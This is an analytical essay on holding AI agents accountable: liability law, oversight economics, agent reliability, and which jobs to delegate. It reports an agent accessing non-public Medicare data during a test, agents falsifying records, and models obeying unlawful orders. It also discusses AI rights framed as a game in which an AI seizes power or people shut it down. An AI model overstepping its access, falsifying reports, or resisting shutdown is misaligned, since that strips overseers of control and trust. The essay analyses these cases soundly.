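Corporations, unlike programs, have people inside them. When a court fines a ferry company, the shareholders lose money and the directors may lose their jobs, so the people who set the company's procedures have a reason to change them. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan finds this arrangement in two thousand years of law about non-human legal persons, including the Roman *universitas*, the Hindu idol, the waqf (an Islamic endowment) and, more recently, rivers. All of them act through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question,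 prosecute, and replace". AI agents reverse the arrangement, because they act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in the responsible position.

The comparison therefore refutes the argument as stated, but a small change preserves most of it. Nobody can hold a worker to account if nothing that happens to the worker matters to it *or to anyone who decides how it will behave*. A corporation passes this test because what happens to it matters to its directors, and a payments program can pass if the vendor and the company lose enough when the program goes wrong. List suggested in 2021 that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are capable of moral reasoning or a person or firm has accepted liability for them.

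The repair is weaker for an AI company, because its engineers may not know how to stop agents from attacking other companies, even if the head of the company orders them to. A director of the ferry company, by contrast, can immediately require an officer to confirm that the doors are shut before any ship leaves port.

### The law as it stands

Courts have so far had little trouble finding someone to hold liable. Under the American *Restatement*, computer programs are instruments of their users. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the legal consequences for the user are the same as for any other faulty instrument.

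In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for false information its chatbot had given a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot in 2022 about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not give such refunds after travel, and the correct policy was on another page of its website. When Moffatt sued, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives said, including the chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision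 does not bind other courts, but few seem likely to accept the airline's argument.

Accountability is harder to establish when liability depends on what someone intended. For example, it matters whether a clerk who helped a forger did so knowingly. A program may have no intentions in the legal sense, so a company might escape liability by using one. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two ways to prevent this. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care. The law already does both with people, for instance when it judges a contract by what a reasonable person would have understood.

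Ayres and Balkin point out that the law sometimes requires proof of what a person actually knew or meant in order to protect that person's liberty. American law, for example, makes it hard for a politician to sue a newspaper for defamation, because people could otherwise stay silent for fear of making an honest mistake. A program has no liberty to protect, and liability does not frighten it into silence. Liability might frighten the vendor into making a chatbot refuse useful questions, but most product safety rules can also make vendors too cautious.

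They also hold that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. Suppose a company bears all of the 10,000 loss if a clerk causes it, but only 40% if a program does. A clerk with a 2% chance of causing the loss costs the company 200 on average. A program with a 5% chance costs it 0.4 × 0.05 × 10,000, which is also 200. The company would have no financial reason to prefer the clerk, although the program causes two and a half times as many losses, and other people would bear the remaining 60% of each loss the program causes.

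The proposal works better for damages than for punishment. Ayres and Balkin would require the people behind a program to have acted reasonably, even where a person doing the same thing would be guilty only if he acted knowingly or recklessly. Making a careless finance director's company repay a supplier seems fair, but imprisoning the director for fraud because he should have tested the program better would be much harsher.

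The European Union has chosen strict liability, which does not require fault, for some of these harms. Member states must write Directive 2024/2853 on defective products into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts will consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, so a maker cannot escape liability merely because the program learned the dangerous behaviour later. A court can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving it.

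But the directive would not help the unpaid supplier. It compensates human beings, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it does not cover a misdirected payment. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI where somebody was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The supplier has to rely on its contract with the company, which still owes it 10,000, and the company on its contract with the vendor.

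### Who answered for the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, searching for answers during a test, got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, he began with an apology. The company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

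The committee asked Kwon why OpenAI had not contacted ministers directly, a question that nobody could usefully have put to the agent. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes his answer that staff saw a technical situation and "wanted to contact the technical counterparties". Accountability is supposed to produce explanations like this. Kwon identified a decision, admitted that it was a mistake and gave the reason for it, so the committee could judge whether the reason was good enough.

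Kwon could also commit OpenAI to changes. He said the company would notify affected parties immediately, even before it fully understood an incident, and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. It now monitored models in real time during tests, he said, with an alarm for forbidden internet contact. He told the committee that because of this, in the week before the hearing, OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours.

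This suggests that OpenAI had become much quicker to report its agents' breaches, but not that it had learned to prevent them. The company seems to have had good control over its emails but much less over its agents, which is the weakness in the comparison with the ferry company.

For 84 days after the breach, the Australian government depended on OpenAI to tell it what had happened. The company therefore largely controlled *p*, the probability of discovery. An owner that can keep a failure quiet bears less of the loss and has less reason to prevent it. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, which would help if the penalty for hiding one outweighed the embarrassment of reporting it. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites, but the committee had to take that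 largely on trust too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also reveal delays in Canberra, so not all of the delay was OpenAI's.

OpenAI said the agent had accessed no personal health records, so there may have been little to compensate. If it had taken a patient's records, a senior executive's apology to a committee would not have been enough for that patient.

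### Giving AI systems something to lose

If a program can't be deterred because it has nothing to lose, one could give it something. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that the law should let sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their argument doesn't depend on consciousness, only on how systems behave in pursuit of their goals. It concerns a future AI that is roughly as capable as a human being and has goals its owner does not share. (Goldstein also co-wrote the argument that AI systems might have wellbeing without experiences.)

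They model the relationship between humanity and such an AI as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For a human owner, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. For the AI, it means trying to take power from people permanently.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

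Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers, and admit that other models of the conflict would give different results.

In this situation, threatening the AI with fines or deletion achieves nothing, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. If an AI had the right to sell its work for computing power and keep what it earned, it would have a reason to go on trading with people, and courts would have something to take away. They could match the fine to the offence, or ban the AI from certain kinds of business, as they can disqualify a dishonest lawyer.

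Fines may work in theory for a machine that feels nothing, because losing computing power sets back its goals, but they would have to be large. If the payments program had 2,000 in its own account and the company discovered one offence in twenty, the expected fine would be at most 100. The account would need to hold 40,000 to deter misconduct worth 2,000 to the program. Losing the money would also have to hinder the program's goals. An empty account might make no difference to a program whose only goal was to pay this month's invoices.

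A company looking for a dependable clerk would have a more basic objection. It chose the program because the program had no interests of its own, and the proposal would give it some. The program would then have something to lose, but it would also have something to gain from a supplier's bribe, just as a human clerk would.

Giving programs rights could also weaken the deterrents on their owners. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use legally independent robots to shield themselves from liability. If the unpaid supplier had to sue the program instead of the vendor, and the program's account held 2,000, the vendor would escape most of the loss. Legislators could keep the vendor liable too, but the supplier would then gain very little from being able to sue the program. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that attributing a program's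 conduct to people and firms achieves the practical aims of advocates of AI personhood. Rajagopalan thinks that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real question is enforcement.

Deciding who had the right would also be difficult. A company can run a thousand copies of a program and delete most of them the same day. If one copy signs a contract and another breaks it, a court would need to know whether they are the same party. Salib discusses how to tell one AI from another, and which AIs should get rights, in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025).

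Others object to rewarding a machine for being dangerous. *Beyond Control*, an essay in favour of AI rights, considers the comparison that thieves do not get to own what they steal just because they can steal it. It answers that governments are much stronger than thieves, and would have to bargain with them too if they weren't. This argument supports making a deal with an AI that people can no longer control, but not giving property to a payments program that the company can switch off.

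Salib and Goldstein largely accept this limit. They expect rights to make little difference to weak systems that people can easily control, and none to systems so powerful that they have nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain from trading with them. Their proposal is meant for the systems in between. They also concede that an AI could use its earnings to become more powerful, and that people might find it hard to take the rights back. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on an AI improving its own abilities without human oversight, and punish breaches more severely than the immediate harm would justify.

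O'Keefe and colleagues propose agents that follow the law. These agents would not need to have property they could lose, but the company would depend entirely on their training having worked.

### When the program gets a job title

Rajagopalan's concern about missing officeholders applies inside companies too. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, of whom 31% described AI as a teammate or employee. About 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart.

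Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group tested whether managers check work more or less carefully depending on who or what they are told produced it. Their July 2026 paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, reports the experiment, which Dunham (2026) describes in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. About 1,200 managers had 20 minutes to review the same five documents, which had errors planted in them. The researchers told one group that the documents came from an AI tool, another that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to them, and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex.

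Whether the work was labelled as an AI employee's or an AI tool's made very little difference to most managers. But among the 23% whose companies list AI agents on the organisation chart, those who thought they were checking an AI employee's work found about 16% fewer errors than those who thought an AI tool had produced it. They were also more likely to ask somebody else to check the work again.

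This result comes from a subgroup, so it needs more caution than a result for the whole sample. The subgroup contains roughly 290 people, or fewer than 100 per label if the groups were equal in size. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they could not assign managers to companies. Firms that put AI agents on their organisation charts may employ different managers or use AI more heavily, so adding the program to a chart might not make managers elsewhere less careful. The researchers did at least plan to study requests for a second opinion, since *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), the experiment's public registration, lists delegation and escalation alongside error detection.

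Wiles thinks the label changes who seems responsible for a mistake. People who find an error in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve did. That explanation fits the requests for a second check better than the idea that managers trusted the AI employee more, because a manager who thinks the work is excellent has no reason to send it to a colleague.

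She advises giving every AI agent an owner who will answer for what it does. The owner can explain a mistake to the supplier and has a reason to prevent the next one. But a company can name an owner merely to have someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to a reviewer who approves three hundred of an AI agent's proposals a day, some of which wrongly freeze borrowers' accounts. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each proposal. The book holds the company responsible for the frozen accounts and treats the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the company designed its oversight badly.

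## Deciding which work to delegate

A reviewer who has 96 seconds for each proposal will probably miss a lot, and a company can estimate beforehand whether that kind of checking is worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability that the program gets a task wrong, *L* the loss if the error goes through, *d* the probability that a reviewer catches an error, and *c* the cost of a check. Checking a task saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average, so it pays if

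*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*.

Suppose the program gets 2% of invoices wrong, each error costs 1,000, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and a check costs 10. A check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16 per invoice, more than the 10 it costs. Missed errors still cost 0.02 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 4 per invoice, so the company pays 14 per invoice with checks and 20 without them.

If reviewers became less careful, the company could lose much more. A 16% fall in the errors they find, like the one linked to the "AI employee" label, would lower *d* from 0.8 to 0.672. Checking would still save more than it costs, but the remaining loss would rise from 4 to 0.02 × 0.328 × 1,000 = 6.56 per invoice, an increase of 64%.

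The company doesn't have to check every invoice. If an error costs roughly the amount of the invoice, a check at these rates is worth its cost of 10 only on invoices above 10 / (0.02 × 0.8) = 625. The program might also flag the invoices on which its confidence is lowest. Suppose it flags 10% of invoices, and these contain 60% of its errors. A check then prevents an average loss of 96 on a flagged invoice and about 7 on any other, so the company should check only the flagged ones. This reduces its total cost from 14 to 11.4 per invoice.

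The rule assumes that the company checks invoices before paying them and that correcting an error costs nothing. If the program improves and gets only 1% of invoices wrong, a check saves 8, which is less than it costs. The company then saves money by stopping the checks, but its loss from bad payments rises from 4 to 10 per invoice, which suppliers may not welcome.

### Why a reviewer might not check

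In practice, the reviewer decides how carefully to check the work. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it to an AI system without checking the result, or delegate it and check. The worker weighs the rewards of success and the penalties of failure against the effort required. The employer has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the effort.

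In the basic model, a worker delegates either every task of a given kind or none of them, because if delegating one is worth the risk, so is delegating the rest. A tiny difference in a worker's ability to check delegated work can therefore determine whether they delegate all of these tasks or do them all themselves.

In the paper's example, success rather than failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. Suppose the worker is bad at checking and doing the task takes effort worth 1. Delegating saves that effort but lowers the worker's expected value from success by 0.10 × 14 = 1.4, so the worker does the task. If a better system succeeds 70% of the time, delegating lowers that value by only 0.7, and the worker hands over everything unchecked. The employer's success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, so it loses 0.05 × 26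 = 1.3 and gains only 0.3 from the effort saved. The employer is worse off with the better system, even though the worker knew exactly how accurate it was.

That example depends on the system being less accurate than the person. A program that reads invoices as well as a clerk does not lower the success rate when nobody checks it, but its reviewer may still check less than the company would like.

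Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model using data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician agreed with the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 cases with the AI system's help. The system alone did so in 14 cases. Its help cut the clinician's time by about a third. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught about 9% of the system's errors, compared with 80% in the invoice example. Huang and colleagues don't present this as a test of the model, and chance could easily explain the difference between 17 and 15 cases.

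In the model, an employer who can observe checking can get more of it by paying for it directly. Often the employer sees only that somebody clicked "approve", and Lumbroso (2026) points out in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that a person can approve work without understanding any of it. Asking the program for an explanation may not help. Lumbroso cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether or not it was right. People did better when they had a source they could check.

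Lumbroso proposes that the record of every important decision include what would have changed the decision. For an invoice, the program might write that it paid because the delivery record shows 40 boxes, and that it would have held the payment if there had been fewer. An auditor can change the delivery record to 38 boxes in a test and see whether the program holds the payment. A false explanation can fail this test, which would be useful with agents like those that falsified their records during the Hugging Face attack. Lumbroso's examples of good practice come mostly from his own projects, so it is not yet clear how much the method would raise *d*.

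### Why a thousand copies are not a staff

If a company's clerks make mistakes on 2% of tasks, and each mistake is independent of the others, the company can expect about 20 mistakes in 1,000 tasks. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so the number of mistakes will be between 11 and 29 about 95% of the time.

Now suppose that copies of one program do the work, with a 2% chance that a shared flaw spoils every task. The average is again 20 failures, but there is a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance of 1,000. If each failure costs 1,000, the company loses either nothing or a million. A company that can easily absorb a loss of 20,000 might not survive losing a million, and a long record without errors doesn't show that it is safe from such a loss.

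Real programs fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a second copy might help with the tasks with mixed results, but not with those that GPT-5 always fails.

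A reviewer who checks ten invoices before the company releases any money, at a cost of 100, will almost certainly find a flaw that affects the whole batch. If the errors were independent, the reviewer would find an average of 0.16 errors in ten invoices. The company should therefore check a few invoices whenever the program, its instructions or an invoice format changes, and limit how much the program can pay out in a day.

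This works only if the reviewer doesn't share the flaw. A copy of the program could accept all ten invoices for the same reason the original approved them, and a model from a different company might too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

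How worrying these numbers are depends on what we compare them with. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that people can't say models agree too much without choosing a standard for independence. Random guessing is a low standard, because a question with one tempting wrong answer will mislead people too. For the company, a better comparison would be two clerks who learned the job from the same manual.

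Companies may not choose the mix of programs that is best for everyone. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared rule can look best to each decision-maker even when it leaves society worse off than less accurate, independent judgments would. If every company's program wrongly rejects the same honest supplier, that supplier has no other company to sell to.

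### How reliable the agents are

The rule for checking requires a value of *p*, which developers' advertised success rates don't provide. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general office and research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, such as refunds and changes to bookings. They ran each task five times. Accuracy rose much more over the period than reliability, by which they mean giving the same result each time, coping with small changes and indicating when a result is likely to be wrong.

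Researchers have scored an agent's consistency on a task as (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Even the best recent models were only modestly consistent. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, so a finance director who rewrites an agent's instructions more politely should test it again.

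The customer-service tasks are the closest to the payments clerk's job. The latest models broke the fewest rules on them, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation for every model. The models also became better at telling their own successes from their failures on these tasks, but not on the general tasks. The company would need that ability to check only flagged invoices. These findings come from a small number of tasks and one way of running the agents on each set, and an AI model judged the violations.

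METR's time horizons show how much a model's success rate depends on the length of the task, measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length for four times in five. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May 2026, at 16 hours or more. The model's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on Ramez Naam's website. An employer who wanted the higher success rate would therefore have to give it tasks no more than a quarter as long.

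An 80% success rate still means a 20% failure rate, ten times the 2% in the invoice example. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The curve allows a rough estimate: if the odds of success are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at 4 hours, they reach 49 to 1, or 98%, at about 20 minutes. But the curve may be wrong for such short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI.

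The estimates for long tasks are also imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The horizons seem to be much shorter on real work. The essay on Naam's website uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, and estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. The tasks in this data come from inside AI companies and are messier than METR's. Matching an invoice to an order is short and has clear rules, so it may be more like a benchmark task, but the company can't know the program's error rate without measuring it on its own invoices.

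### Four jobs compared

In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis (2026) recommends delegating tasks that are "bounded, observable, reversible, and supported by objective checks". In the rule for checking, bounded and reversible tasks have a low *L*, and observable tasks with objective checks have a high *d*. These are good criteria, but they don't cover whether it helps that the worker wants nothing for itself, which depends on the main risk in the job.

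| Job | Main risk | Effect of having no self-interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving routine invoices | Theft, favours and skipped checks | Removes most of it |
| Marking anonymous examinations | Poor judgment | Leaves it |
| Advising a client whose interests differ from the provider's | Advice that serves the provider | Leaves it |
| Carrying out orders that may be unlawful | Obedience | Removes a safeguard |

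The argument for the program works best for routine invoices. Companies audit payments clerks mainly because clerks can gain by cheating. A program with nothing to gain won't steer payments to a favored firm unless somebody tells it to. It can still make mistakes, fall for forgeries or bend a rule to meet a deadline, but the company can limit the damage. For example, it can hold approved payments overnight and have a person phone the supplier before anyone changes its bank details. Spinellis would not give an agent final responsibility for irreversible transactions, and the delay gives a person time to stop the payment.

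Companies usually divide financial work so that no one person can both take money and hide the loss. Spinellis cites Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson concealed his trading losses. Leeson effectively controlled both his trading and the office that recorded it. If copies of one program approve the invoices and reconcile the accounts, they have no motive to collude, but both can make the same mistake, so one may not catch the other's error. A person or a very different kind of software should do one of the jobs.

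Anonymous examinations already prevent most self-interested marking, because a marker who doesn't know whose script it is can't favour a friend's child. Some markers still rush because they are tired or paid by the script, and a program would have neither reason to rush. But the main risk is that the marker misjudges the answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had models score philosophical arguments in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The models fell short of human performance, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Marking a philosophy essay is a similar task, while marking arithmetic with an answer key is much easier to check.

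Shared errors are especially unfair in an examination. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, the marking model gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own and marked down right answers to questions it had got wrong. A program that marked this way without an answer key would be hardest on students who could answer questions it could not. The usual remedy is for a senior examiner to re-mark some scripts. But if the program is unfair to a kind of answer that 3% of students give, a random sample of 50 scripts will contain only one or two of them, so the board should also choose unusual scripts to re-mark.

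When a pension provider advises a client, the client may do best in a cheap fund while the provider earns more from an expensive one. A human adviser on commission shares the provider's interest in selling the expensive fund. Replacing the adviser with a program removes the commission, but the provider still writes the instructions, so the conflict of interest remains. The client may also lose some protection, because a human adviser who has a conscience, or who cares about their reputation with future employers, might quietly recommend the cheap fund.

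Clients can't easily check the advice they get, because they ask for it when they can't judge the funds themselves. Their *d* is therefore low, and it may take twenty years to discover that the advice was bad. A second opinion from another firm's program is less useful if both firms rent the same model. A regulator can check more easily by asking the program the same question thousands of times and changing only how much the provider earns from each fund, which nobody could do with a human adviser. If the recommendations change, the program is serving the provider. Without such a test, clients would do better with a firm that earns the same whatever they buy.

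The last job involves **orders that may be unlawful**. Suppose a finance director asks for invoices with false dates before an audit. A human clerk might refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. In the dice experiments, people refused such orders much more often than GPT-4 did, and the difference grows when a scheme needs several workers to comply. If five clerks each comply 42% of the time and decide independently, all five will comply only 1.3% of the time (0.42⁵). Five copies of GPT-4 that always decided alike would all comply 93% of the time.

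Rates from a dice game may not carry over to an office, where clerks also influence each other. But a director who replaces the clerks with a program needs far fewer people to cooperate. A company could use a program trained to refuse unlawful orders and have it send doubtful ones to a lawyer who doesn't report to the director. If the person giving the orders also controls the program and whoever reviews its work, the company should keep people in the job.

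### If the machine is conscious

If the program turned out to have experiences, *p*, *d* and *L* would not change, because it would still be the same program. The case for using it to approve invoices would be a little weaker, since the company could no longer argue that the program has no benefit of its own to pursue because it has no experiences. The company would have to look for signs that the program was pursuing such a benefit, for instance by comparing how it behaves when it expects to be replaced and when it doesn't.

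Feelings would not restore the safeguard against unlawful orders either. A program that obeyed 93% of dishonest instructions would obey just as many after people discovered that it had feelings. But if giving a false date distressed it, the director who gave the order would be wronging the program as well as breaking the law.

If the program were conscious, the costs would change most, because the company might be wronging the program and has not counted its welfare. Some of the best ways to test a program would also become harder to justify, such as staging its replacement to see how it reacts, or running it thousands of times and deleting every copy. A company that gave up those tests for the program's sake would know less about how far to rely on it.
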